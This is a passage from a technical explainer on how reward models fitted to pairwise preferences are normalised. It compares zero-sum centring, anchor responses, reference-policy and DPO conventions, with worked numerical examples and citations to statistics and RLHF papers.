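where gᵤ is type u's gap between a and b. The log-odds are the sum of the gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. The authors tested this by training Llama-3-8B, a language model from 2024, as a reward model on chatbot comparisons relabelled by three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary fitting to anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and fitting to unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. To get those labels, they resampled the three types' preferences on each pair until all three agreed, which is easy in a simulation and expensive with people.

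## How is zero-sum normalisation imposed during estimation?

Zero-sum normalisation requires that

Σₐ r(s,a) = 0 for every state s.

With K actions in a state, adding c(s) to every reward raises the sum by K·c(s), so exactly one shift brings it to zero. An analyst can apply that shift after fitting or impose the zero-sum constraint during fitting, and some fitting procedures satisfy it automatically. These approaches give the same numbers if every response has its own score, but they differ when one network produces all the scores. For language models, it is also infeasible to sum over every possible text.

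### Subtracting the mean or constraining the fit

The simplest method is to fit the rewards in any way at all and then subtract each state's average:

r₀(s,a) = r(s,a) − (1/K) Σ_b r(s,b).

This operation gives the same (1, 0, −1) as before for prompts A and B. It is called a projection because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. It moves the rewards along the flat direction (1, 1, 1) onto the plane of zero-sum vectors.

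Alternatively, the analyst can restrict the search to that plane from the start. With three responses, the analyst fits two rewards x and y and sets the third to −x − y. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent for school assessment, where teachers compare pairs of essays instead of marking them. Its Bayesian model draws the essays' scores from a normal distribution restricted to vectors that sum to zero.

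To see that the two methods agree, let r̂ maximise the likelihood with no constraint. Its centred version r̂₀ has the same gaps and therefore the same likelihood. No zero-sum candidate can beat it, since the unconstrained search already considered them all. So r̂₀ also solves the constrained problem, and if the maximum is unique up to a shift, it is the only solution. The Bayesian version agrees too. If r̄ is the state's average reward, then

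Σ r² = Σ r₀² + K r̄²,

so a normal prior with the same variance for every score treats the average and the centred scores as independent. The comparisons carry information only about the centred scores. Drawing unrestricted scores and centring each draw thus gives the same posterior distribution as the restricted prior.

Zero-sum normalisation removes only one constant per state. If a state has two pairs of responses and no comparison links them, each pair has its own free constant, so the rule can't fix the levels of both. For example, if the reward gaps within the pairs are 2 and 1, the rewards (1, −1) and (0.5, −0.5) fit, but so do (2, 0) and (−0.5, −1.5). Both sets of four rewards sum to zero.

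### Gradient steps that preserve the sum

Suppose a beats b in state s, and let p = σ(r(s,a) − r(s,b)) be the model's probability of this result. The derivative of log p is 1 − p with respect to r(s,a) and −(1 − p) with respect to r(s,b). A gradient step therefore raises r(s,a) and lowers r(s,b) by the same amount, so the sum of rewards over the actions in s can't change.

Prompt A's scores start at (0, 0, 0), with a step size of 0.1. First, the best response beats the middle one. The model gave this outcome a probability of 0.5, so the step is 0.05 and the scores become (0.05, −0.05, 0). Then the middle response beats the worst. The model gave this a probability of 0.4875, so the step is 0.05125 and the scores become (0.05, 0.00125, −0.05125). They still sum to zero, and will however many more steps follow. Scores that start at (1, 1, 1) keep their sum of 3 and end up near (2, 1, 0).

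The argument applies separately to each connected piece of the comparison graph. In the example with two separate pairs, gradient ascent from zero makes the rewards in each pair sum to zero, so both pairs have the same average reward. This equality results from the starting point, and the data contain no evidence for it.

All this assumes plain gradient ascent. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the winner's and loser's steps can differ in size and the sum can drift from zero.

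### The smallest rewards that fit

Another route to the same answer is to penalise large rewards slightly, by maximising

ℓ(r) − (λ/2) Σ r²,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood and λ is a small positive number. The identity Σ r² = Σ r₀² + K r̄² shows what happens. The likelihood doesn't depend on r̄, so the only effect of a nonzero average is to increase the penalty, and the maximum has r̄ = 0 exactly, for any positive λ. The penalty also shrinks the gaps, but this effect disappears as λ goes to zero, provided that the likelihood has a finite maximum to begin with.

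In the limit, the estimate is the best-fitting reward function with the smallest sum of squares, known as the minimum-norm solution. For prompt A, that sum is 5 for (2, 1, 0), 50 for (−3, −4, −5) and 2 for (1, 0, −1). In general it is 2 + 3r̄², where r̄ is the average reward, so it is smallest when the average is zero. Gradient ascent from zero finds the same solution because the rewards sum to zero at every step.

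### What changes when responses share weights

In a reward model for language, one set of weights produces every score, so the equal and opposite pushes now act on the weights.

The crude model from the last section sets the reward to w times length in hundreds of words. If w starts at 0 and a 200-word response beats a 100-word one, the derivative with respect to w is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A step size of 0.1 then gives w = 0.05 and rewards of 0.10 and 0.05. The gap widens, as it should, but both rewards rise, and their sum goes from 0 to 0.15.

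For a network, write ∇r for the gradient of a response's score with respect to the weights. After a small step on a comparison that a won against b, the score of any response c changes by approximately

step size × (1 − p) × (∇r(a) − ∇r(b)) · ∇r(c).

These changes need not sum to zero over the responses to a prompt. Since c can be a response to a different prompt, a comparison on one prompt also shifts the score levels of others. If the last layer adds a constant b₀ to every score, the derivatives of the two scores with respect to b₀ cancel in every comparison, so b₀ keeps its initial value throughout training. A penalty on squared weights doesn't restore the zero sum either, because small weights can still produce scores with a nonzero average.

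Constraining the fit and subtracting the mean afterwards can now also give different results. The length model gives zero-sum rewards to responses of 100 and 200 words only if w = 0, so the constraint would remove the effect of length. Fitting freely to w = 1 and then subtracting the mean gives rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, which preserves the difference between them. The two methods agree if centring any model in the family gives another model in the family.

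When the possible responses form a short list, the network can easily ensure that their scores sum to zero by computing all K scores and subtracting their average before returning them. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the subtraction changes neither the loss nor its gradients, and training proceeds as it would without this step.

### Linear rewards and an error bound

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards of the form r(s,a) = θ · φ(s,a). The vector φ lists d known features of the prompt and response, such as the output of a pretrained language model without its last layer, and θ gives their weights. To make θ identifiable, they assume that

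θ₁ + … + θ_d = 0 and ‖θ‖ ≤ B.

The sum here runs over the weights, not over the rewards. The two coincide when there is a single prompt and each response has its own indicator feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for the others, since θ is then just the list of rewards. In other cases the constraint can do something quite different:

| Features | Effect of making the weights sum to zero |
|---|---|
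| One indicator per response, one prompt | Rewards sum to zero |
| One indicator per response, prompts A and B | One constant is still free: A can go up by 5 while B goes down by 5 |
| (1, 1) for one response and (1, 0) for the other | The first response has reward θ₁ + θ₂ = 0, as under anchor normalisation |
| Length only | θ = 0, so every reward is zero |

In the last row, the constraint is no longer a normalisation, because it rules out reward functions that the data could have distinguished. The constraint is harmless if shifting θ in some direction leaves every gap unchanged and that direction's coordinates don't sum to zero. Any θ can then be shifted along that direction until it meets the constraint.

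The constraint's job is to turn a bound on gaps into a bound on parameters. Let Σ be the average, over the n comparisons, of the matrix (φ(s,a) − φ(s,b))(φ(s,a) − φ(s,b))ᵀ. With indicator features, this is the graph Laplacian without the curvature weights. Let e = θ̂ − θ\* be the error of the maximum likelihood estimate. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any λ > 0 and with probability at least 1 − δ,

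√(eᵀ(Σ + λI)e) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

C is a universal constant, and γ is the curvature of the logistic log-likelihood at the largest gap that the bounds on θ and φ allow. (The lemma takes that gap to be LB, where L is the greatest length of a feature vector. Two such vectors can differ by 2L, and the paper's later theorem on rankings uses 2LB.)

If a direction of θ cancels from every comparison, Σ gives errors in that direction no weight, but adding λI does. The data can't limit these errors, so the guarantee relies on the bound B, which introduces a λB² term. Zhu and colleagues point out that λ can be zero in their guarantee if Σ is invertible, or if every permitted θ is orthogonal to the directions that cancel. For a single prompt with indicator features and a connected graph, the only direction that cancels is (1, …, 1), and zero-sum vectors are orthogonal to it. If annotators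 compare each pair of three responses equally often, Σ has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 1. On zero-sum vectors, √(eᵀΣe) is then the ordinary length of the error e, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The free reward level also complicates how Zhu and colleagues choose a policy. Picking the response with the highest fitted reward can fail badly. In one example with four actions, the expected loss is at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are. They therefore subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each policy's estimated reward. Unless a reference feature vector is subtracted first, this allowance includes uncertainty about the level. For the response with features (1, 1) in the table, which is always compared with (1, 0), the uncertainty factor is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the comparisons give a good estimate of the reward gap between the two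 responses. Subtracting the other response's features brings the factor below 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

### Deep networks and a bound on regret

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, constrain the rewards themselves by assuming that both the true and the estimated rewards sum to zero over a finite set of actions in every state. They call this a normalisation rather than a restriction.

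The assumption matters at one step of their proof. Let eᵢ be the error in the estimated reward of action i, and let nᵢⱼ be the number of the N comparisons that involve actions i and j. The likelihood controls errors in the gaps, and to get from these to errors in the rewards, the proof uses

Σ_{i<j} (nᵢⱼ/N)(eᵢ − eⱼ)² ≥ λ₂ Σᵢ eᵢ²,

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian. This holds if the errors sum to zero, which they do when both reward functions are zero-sum. Without that, an estimate could be 5 too high for all three responses, making the left side 0 and the right side 75λ₂.

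The graph must be connected for λ₂ to be positive, and well connected for the error bound to be small. In an example with four actions, Luo and colleagues compare a₁ with a₂ and a₂ with a₃ many times, but a₃ with a₄ only once. As the other comparisons accumulate, 1/λ₂ grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and the error bound grows with it. Comparing every pair equally often makes λ₂ as large as possible.

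What they ultimately bound is regret, the average shortfall in true reward from choosing the action with the highest estimated reward. Regret depends on how often the estimate picks the wrong action and how much worse that action is. Both are easier to control when the best action is clearly the best, and their margin condition expresses this. For every alternative action and every t between 0 and ½, the share of states where the best action's chance of beating the alternative is at most ½ + t must not exceed

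c·t^(α/(1−α)),

with α between 0 and 1. If c = 2 and α = ½, at most 10% of states can have a win rate of 55% or less. Raising α to ⅔ cuts that to 0.5%. The condition concerns only win rates, so no choice of normalisation can affect it.

If D is the mean squared error of the zero-sum rewards, regret is at most a constant times D^(1/(3−2α)). Without the margin condition, the exponent is ⅓. When D is 0.01, the constant is therefore multiplied by 0.22 without the condition, by 0.1 when α = ½, and by nearly 0.01 as α approaches 1.

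For a suitably sized network and N comparisons, the regret bound falls, apart from logarithmic factors, like

N^(−q/((d+2q)(3−2α))),

where d is the dimension of the input and q measures how smooth the true reward is. This is slow. With d = 10 and q = 2, halving the bound takes about 128 times as much data when α is close to 1, and 16,384 times as much when α = ½. Real performance can be much better than an upper bound. In simulations with ten-dimensional states, two actions and 16,384 training comparisons, a broad range of network sizes came close to the lowest regret observed. Replacing some of the preferences with near coin tosses made regret worse, as the margin condition would suggest.

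Regret doesn't depend on the zero-sum rule, because a shift never changes which action has the highest score. The proof uses the rule partway through to give "the error of the reward function" a definite meaning.

### From a sum to an average

A language model has too many possible responses for any computer to add up their rewards. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^4699 sequences of 1,000 tokens, and if there is no limit on length, the sum generally has no finite value. Using the average reward instead wouldn't help much even where it is possible. Nearly all of the sequences are gibberish, so the zero point would depend on how the reward model scores text unlike anything in its training data.

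The workable replacement is an average under a distribution μ that produces realistic responses:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = 0.

Subtracting the average reward under μ is the zero-sum rule when μ is uniform over a finite list of responses. A developer can estimate this average by sampling m responses to the prompt, scoring them and taking the mean. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of sixteen samples has a standard error of 0.25. The normalised rewards depend on the choice of μ. Prompt A's rewards (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, −1) under equal probabilities, but (0.5, −0.5, −1.5) under probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

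### A penalty on each pair

Sampling extra responses for every prompt is expensive, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found a way to do the centring during training with the responses already in the dataset. They were combining several reward models, and taking a median or minimum across models makes no sense if each has its own constant for each prompt. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ to prompt x, they add to the training loss

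η (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²,

averaged over pairs, with η = 0.01 in their experiments on summaries and chatbot answers. (The paper prints a plus sign in front of this term in an objective to be maximised, which would favour large sums. The code of EasyDeL, an open-source training library, adds the term to a loss to be minimised, which is the right way round.)

With one pair per prompt, the penalty need not affect the gap between the two rewards. The likelihood depends only on their difference and the penalty only on their sum, so a sufficiently flexible model can fit any gap g with rewards g/2 and −g/2, which sum to zero.

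With three responses and all three pairs, they conflict. The rewards (1, 0, −1) already sum to zero, but the pairs have sums of 1, 0 and −1. No shift can make all three sums vanish. Adding c to every reward changes the total of their squares from 2 to 2 + 12c², so zero-sum rewards are still the best choice of level, and the only way to reduce the penalty further is to shrink the gaps. If annotators compare each pair equally often, in unlimited numbers, the fitted rewards are:

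| η | Rewards | Fitted probability, best over middle | Fitted probability, best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-sum) | 1, 0, −1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 0.001 | 0.995, 0, −0.995 | 0.730 | 0.880 |
| 0.01 | 0.954, 0, −0.954 | 0.722 | 0.871 |
| 0.1 | 0.702, 0, −0.702 | 0.669 | 0.803 |

The distortion is about 5% at the recommended penalty strength and 30% at ten times that strength. More data wouldn't remove it, because the penalty is added to the average loss and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

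The zero-sum penalty can distort the rewards fitted by a rigid model even with one pair per prompt. Suppose every pair has a 100-word and a 200-word response, the longer one wins 73.1% of the time, and reward is w times length in hundreds of words, with no constant term. The scores w and 2w sum to 3w, which is zero only when w = 0, so the penalty shrinks w. At η = 0.01, the fitted w falls from 1 to about 0.55. Adding a constant of −1.5w to every score would make the scores sum to zero without changing the difference between them. If lengths varied between prompts, the model would need a separate offset for each prompt, which a large network can learn, at least approximately.

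The penalty also determines which distribution the centring uses. If the model can set each prompt's level freely, the shift that minimises the penalty is minus the average reward of the responses in that prompt's pairs, so μ is the distribution of responses in the dataset. With one pair per prompt, the average covers only two responses, so a response's score depends on which response it is compared with. For prompt A, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5 if annotators compare the best and middle responses, but 1 and −1 if they compare the best and worst. A network that pools many similar prompts will smooth out some of this variation.

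The penalty is now a standard option in training software. TRL, a widely used library documented in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, offers it as a setting called `center_rewards_coefficient`. The guide recommends a value of 0.01, but the setting is off by default, including in a later edition of the guide. EasyDeL's *reward config* turns it on by default at 0.1, although its usage example sets it to 0.01. Two developers who train on the same comparisons, one with each library's defaults, could therefore get noticeably different gaps between rewards as well as different reward levels.

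### One shift for the model or one for each prompt

Hugging Face's guide also mentions the older and simpler practice of subtracting a reward model's average score from all its scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did a version of this in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, where they trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. After fitting the reward model, they shifted its output so that the dataset's human-written reference summaries scored zero on average.

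That shift adds the same number to the scores for every prompt. Suppose a reward model scores prompt A's responses (2, 1, 0) and prompt B's (−3, −4, −5). The overall average is −1.5, so the global shift adds 1.5 to every score, giving (3.5, 2.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −2.5, −3.5). The scores now average zero overall, but prompt A's are still five points higher than prompt B's. Centring each prompt separately gives (1, 0, −1) for both.

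A global shift thus fixes only one combination of the free constants and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. A separate shift for each prompt removes those differences. Hugging Face justifies the penalty by noting that adding a constant to all rewards leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, but a global shift would be enough to resolve that ambiguity. Because the penalty applies to every pair, it also pulls each prompt's own level towards zero, as Eisenstein and colleagues intended when they wrote the constant as a function of the prompt.

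## How does zero-sum normalisation compare with other conventions?

Zero-sum normalisation makes the rewards for each prompt sum to zero, with every response weighted equally. Other conventions put all the weight on one response, or weight each response by how likely a given policy is to produce it. Preference comparisons provide no evidence for one convention over another, but the conventions differ in what a reward of zero means and in how the rewards are affected by scarce data or changes to the list of responses.

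### The linear rules

The common rules all have the same form. Choose a distribution μ(a|s) over the actions in each state and a number g(s), and require

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

As with the zero-sum rule, exactly one member of each equivalence class satisfies this, and an analyst can get to it from any other member r by computing

r(s,a) − Σ_b μ(b|s) r(s,b) + g(s).

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use this family for rewards that they infer from people's choices over time. Equal weights with g = 0 give the zero-sum rule. Putting all the weight on one action gives anchor normalisation, and the anchor can be a different action in each state. Taking μ to be a policy, such as the language model before RLHF, gives reference-policy centring. (When one decision affects the next, switching conventions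 takes more than a subtraction.)

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, state a slightly broader condition. If the comparison graph is connected, any rule of the form Σ bᵢrᵢ = 0 fixes the scores, as long as the weights bᵢ, some of which can be negative, don't add up to zero. The weights (1, 0, −1) do add up to zero. For prompt A, they would force the best and worst responses to have equal rewards, which contradicts the data, and would still leave the overall level of the rewards undetermined.

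*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes μ, which only picks one reward function from an equivalence class, from the reference policy π_ref, which is part of the training objective. A developer may use the same distribution for both but doesn't have to.

Zero-sum and anchor rules are both still widely used. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) describes them as the two usual choices and adopts the anchor. Its model does not specify the noise distribution, so the unit of the scores must also be fixed by convention, usually by setting the coefficient of one covariate to 1.

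### Two rules built on exponentials

Bradley and Terry's original rule makes the strengths sum to one. Since w = exp(r), this means Σ exp(r) = 1, and the amount to subtract from each reward is log Σ exp(r), which isn't a weighted average with fixed weights. Wu and colleagues point out that this differs from making the rewards sum to zero. (The zero-sum rule makes the strengths *multiply* to one.)

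Under this rule, prompt A's strengths are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These are also the probabilities that each response ranks first among the three under the Plackett–Luce model, so the normalised reward is the logarithm of a choice probability. Van der Laan and colleagues start from this reward because it requires no anchor and an analyst can estimate it directly from observed choices, and they convert it to another convention only when they need one.

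Direct preference optimisation (DPO) brings in its own rule. For a reward r, the policy that maximises the standard training objective is

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ_b π_ref(b|s) exp(r(s,b)/β).

Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + β log Z(s).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the Bradley–Terry probability. Developers can therefore drop it and fit the first term to the comparisons, with the language model itself as π. The reward that they fit implicitly, β log(π/π_ref), is the member of the equivalence class for which Z(s) = 1, or

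Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) = 1.

This constraint holds automatically because a language model's probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of this form, so the constraint doesn't exclude any preferences that the Bradley–Terry model allows.

Here are prompt A's rewards of 2, 1 and 0 under each convention:

| Convention | Amount subtracted | Best | Middle | Worst |
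|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Worst response as anchor | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Centring with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Strengths sum to one | 2.41 | −0.41 | −1.41 | −2.41 |
| DPO, uniform reference, β = 1 | 1.31 | 0.69 | −0.31 | −1.31 |

A score of zero under DPO's rule means that the trained model is as likely to produce the response as the reference model was. The middle response scores −0.31 because its probability falls from 0.333 to 0.245. Zero therefore has a meaning under this rule, but it doesn't indicate whether the response is good.

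The zero point set by β log Z(s) also depends on β. At β = 10 the scores are (0.97, −0.03, −1.03), which is close to zero-sum. At β = 0.1 they are (0.11, −0.89, −1.89), which is close to setting the best response's score to zero. β log Z(s) approaches the average reward under π_ref as β grows, and the highest reward as β shrinks. Two developers who fit the same comparisons equally well with different values of β will agree on the reward gaps but not on the levels.

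### Standard errors and the choice of anchor

Wu and colleagues compare the linear rules by the variance of the estimated scores and favour zero-sum. The Fisher information matrix has no ordinary inverse because of its flat direction, but it has a pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix in every other direction and gives zero in the flat one. They prove that in large samples this pseudoinverse is the variance matrix of the zero-sum estimates.

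The cost of an anchor then takes a few lines to work out. Let uⱼ be the zero-sum estimate for item j, with n items in all. If item i is the anchor, the score of item j is uⱼ − uᵢ, and its variance is

Var(uⱼ) + Var(uᵢ) − 2 Cov(uⱼ, uᵢ).

Add this up over all the items, including i itself. The covariances sum to Cov(Σuⱼ, uᵢ), which is zero because the zero-sum estimates always add up to zero. That leaves

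Σⱼ Var(uⱼ − uᵢ) = Σⱼ Var(uⱼ) + n·Var(uᵢ).

So an anchor adds n times its own variance to the total. For general weights μ, the addition is n·Var(Σ μᵢuᵢ), which is zero only when the weights are equal. The zero-sum rule is therefore the only linear rule that minimises the total variance, which is the theorem that Wu and colleagues prove. (Their printed proof omits the factor n from the extra term. The term is positive with or without it, so the theorem stands.)

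For prompt A, with 1,000 comparisons of each pair, the standard errors are:

| Convention | Best | Middle | Worst | Sum of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 0.039 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.0042 |
| Worst response as anchor | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.0087 |
| Centring with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0051 |
| Strengths sum to one, or DPO as above | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.0054 |

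The theorem doesn't cover the rules in the last row because they aren't linear. But when the rewards change slightly, log Σ exp(r) changes by the average of those changes, weighted by the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. In large samples, these rules therefore have the same standard errors as centring with those weights.

The differences are larger when the anchor has little data. In March 2020, members of the statistics department at Carnegie Mellon University ran a survey about favourite online activities during the pandemic. The 52 respondents made 750 comparisons among 21 activities, an average of about 71 per activity. By default, the R package BradleyTerry2 uses the first item in the data as its anchor, which here was "Virtual Meeting", an activity that appeared in only 8 comparisons. With that anchor, all the other activities had very wide confidence intervals, and Wu and colleagues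 found it hard to say that people preferred any activity to another. Under the zero-sum rule, the interval for "Virtual Meeting" was wide and the others were relatively narrow.

The electrical analogy gives a lower bound on these errors. A comparison adds at most 0.25 to the conductance between two items, and the wires at "Virtual Meeting" have a total conductance of at most 2. The resistance between it and any other activity is therefore at least 0.5, which makes that activity's standard error at least 0.71, however many times respondents compared that activity with the remaining nineteen. Under the zero-sum rule, an error of 0.7 in the position of "Virtual Meeting" relative to the rest moves each of the other scores by only 0.7/21, or about 0.03.

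### Why the differences are no more precise

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that zero-sum normalisation makes comparisons between items more precise. A constant cancels from uⱼ − uₖ, so the estimated gap between any two items has the same variance under every convention. Using "Virtual Meeting" as the anchor therefore doesn't make the ranking of the other twenty activities less precise. The intervals changed because the anchored ones describe the gap between each activity and "Virtual Meeting", which really is uncertain, while the zero-sum ones describe the gap between each activity and the average of all 21.

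The choice still matters to people who see only a chart or a list of standard errors. They also need the covariances to work out the error of a gap between two scores, and without them they are likely to combine the standard errors as if the scores were independent. For example, the gap between prompt A's best and middle responses has a true standard error of 0.061. Combining the two errors in the anchor row gives 0.093, which is far too large. Combining those in the zero-sum row gives 0.051, which is too small because scores that must add up to zero tend to err in opposite directions.

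Firth (1998), in *QV Calculator*, offers a way to report the errors that doesn't depend on the convention. Only contrasts (combinations of scores whose weights sum to zero) are identified, so he looks for numbers t₁, …, t_k, called quasi-variances, such that

Var(rᵢ − rⱼ) ≈ tᵢ + tⱼ for every pair.

His example is a regression for damage to five types of ship, with type 1 as the reference. The software lists standard errors of 0.231 for type 2 and 0.307 for type 5. Combining these gives a standard error of 0.384 for the difference between the two types, but the full covariance matrix gives 0.258. The square roots of the quasi-variances are 0.113 and 0.232, which combine to 0.258. The approximation's relative errors are all below 1% here, and Firth (2004) later gave bounds for the general case in *Quasi-variances*.

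With three responses, the three equations have an exact solution. Prompt A's quasi-standard errors are 0.050, 0.036 and 0.050 under any of the conventions. BradleyTerry2 has a function that computes them, described in *Quasi Variances for Estimated Abilities* (2025), so someone who keeps the package's default anchor can still report usable errors.

### Penalties that depend on the convention

All of this assumes a fit by maximum likelihood alone. If the analyst also penalises large scores, the convention can change the gaps themselves.

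Suppose we have 1,000 comparisons of each pair for prompt A, with win rates equal to the true probabilities, and fit the rewards by maximising the log-likelihood minus 50 times the sum of squared rewards. Under the zero-sum rule, the fitted rewards are (0.82, 0, −0.82). The penalty shrinks both gaps from 1 to 0.82, so they remain equal. With the worst response fixed at zero, the fitted rewards are (1.33, 0.54, 0). The penalty pulls the other two rewards towards zero, which leaves gaps of 0.79 and 0.54 and makes the middle response look closer to the worst than to the best. Fixing the best response at zero instead would reverse the two gaps.

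The same problem arises in regressions with categories such as race or region, where software usually drops one group and measures the others against it. *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers* (2024) argues that penalising the coefficients under this convention biases every group's estimate towards the reference group. It also cites a finding that fewer than half of recent social science publications reported which category was the reference.

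For an analyst who wants to penalise the scores, this is a better reason to prefer zero-sum than the theorem about total variance, because it concerns the quantities that the data identify. A prior on the scores raises the same issue if it treats the anchor differently from the other items.

### Anchors that mean something

In economics, the anchor is often a meaningful option in its own right. Models of consumer choice include an outside option, such as buying nothing, and set its payoff to zero. John Rust used such an anchor in 1987 in a model of when a bus company replaces its engines. In medicine, the natural anchor is standard care. A score of 0.8 then means "0.8 better than what the patient would otherwise get", which is much easier to use than "0.8 better than the average of the treatments on this list".

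If the anchor's true reward is known in every state, anchor normalisation also recovers the correct reward levels, including the differences between states. But that knowledge must come from outside the comparisons. Suppose that doing nothing is harmless for one patient and fatal for another. Setting its reward to zero for both is still a valid normalisation, but zero then represents a harmless outcome for one patient and death for the other, so their scores can't be meaningfully compared.

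Language models have no obvious counterpart to doing nothing. A model can refuse any prompt, but refusal is the right response to some prompts and a failure on others. Another candidate is a human-written answer to the same prompt, which Rafailov and colleagues mention was used as a baseline in earlier work. This anchors the reward to a different answer for each prompt, so its zero depends on how good that answer is.

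### When the anchor is rare

An anchor with a clear meaning can still be a poor basis for estimation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows this in simulations where an analyst tries to recover an agent's reward from a series of its choices. The agent has five actions, and one of them, the anchor, has a true reward of zero in every state.

The experiments compare an older method, DeepPQR, with a new one, GenPQR. Both start from the same estimate of the agent's policy. DeepPQR then estimates a key quantity using only the steps at which the agent took the anchor action, while GenPQR learns from all the steps. The errors below are mean squared errors of the recovered reward, averaged over 100 runs:

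| Trajectories | Steps with the anchor | DeepPQR error | GenPQR error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 311 (16%) | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1,559 (16%) | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 6,280 (25%) | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DeepPQR and GenPQR perform similarly when there is plenty of anchor data. In another experiment, the number of actions rose from 5 to 40 while the number of trajectories stayed at 2,500, so the number of anchor steps fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

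Both methods put the zero at the same anchor, so these results don't count against anchor normalisation itself. DeepPQR did worse because it discarded the steps without that anchor.

One further test, with 20 actions, did change the convention. It used a second dataset that recorded states and outcomes but not actions. From this the analyst can estimate the average reward in each state under the agent's own policy, and use it as g(s), with that policy as μ. With 100 extra trajectories, the error was about the same as GenPQR's with the anchor (0.45 and 0.44). With 5,000, it was 0.21. Some of this improvement must come from the extra data, and the experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of changing the convention.

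Theory also gives a reason to expect trouble from rare actions. GenPQR's error bound contains the factor √C, where C is the largest value of μ(a|s)/π(a|s) over all states and actions, and π is the agent's policy, which produced the data. If μ always takes the anchor action and the agent takes it 10% of the time in every state, C is 10. C has its smallest possible value, 1, when μ is the same as π.

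Zero-sum normalisation can do poorly by this measure. With five actions, μ gives each a weight of 0.2, so if the agent takes one of them only 1% of the time, C is 20. This is worse than the anchor because equal weights require an estimate for every action, including rare ones, while an anchor requires only one action with good data. The measure is an upper bound, so the actual errors may rank differently, but it suggests centring on a distribution that resembles the data when some actions are rare.

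### When the list of responses changes

A zero-sum score depends on which other responses are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fourth response to prompt A, with a reward of −5 on the scale where the others have 2, 1 and 0. The average falls from 1 to −0.5, so the zero-sum scores of the original three rise from (1, 0, −1) to (2.5, 1.5, 0.5), although the responses themselves are no better. A developer who kept only responses with positive scores would reject the worst of the original three before the addition and accept it afterwards.

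If the anchor is one of the original responses, adding a new response doesn't change the original scores. Under reference-policy centring, the effect depends on how likely the new response is. If the original weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and the new response gets 1% of the probability, taken proportionally from the others, their scores rise by about 0.055. Weighting by likelihood seems right for text, since a language model can always produce something terrible, and terrible responses that it almost never produces shouldn't shift the zero point much.

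When the strengths are made to sum to one, adding a bad response barely changes the other scores, but adding a very good one lowers them a lot. A response with a reward of −5 has a strength of 0.007 on the scale where the others have 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so adding it lowers their scores by less than 0.001. Adding a response with a reward of 7 would lower them by 4.6, compared with 1.5 under the zero-sum rule.

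Duplicates cause a subtler problem for zero-sum normalisation. If the best response appears twice on the list, perhaps with a comma moved, the average reward rises from 1 to 1.25, so every normalised score falls by 0.25. Centring on a policy avoids this if the two versions split the original's probability.

The same dependence makes it harder to combine studies. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that analysts can combine two sets of comparisons only if at least one item appears in both. Suppose one study compares prompt A's three responses, and another compares the worst of them with the response worth −5. Under the zero-sum rule, the shared response scores −1 in the first study and 2.5 in the second. If both studies use it as the anchor, their scores are (2, 1, 0) and (0, −5), which are already on the same scale. To combine the zero-sum scores, a reader has to identify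 the shared response and subtract 3.5 from the second study's scores.

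## Does the unidentified constant change the trained policy?

If a language model answers each prompt once and its answers don't affect which prompts come next, adding a constant c(s) to every reward for prompt s doesn't change the best policy. The constant can still affect how training reaches that policy. It can also change the best policy if a developer transforms the rewards, or combines several reward models, in a non-linear way.

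### The best policy stays the same

Adding the same number to two rewards doesn't change which is larger, so the ranking of the responses to a prompt stays the same. In best-of-n selection, the developer samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so the added number doesn't change which of those n responses the developer keeps.

For the regularised objective, take any policy π. Its expected reward on a prompt becomes

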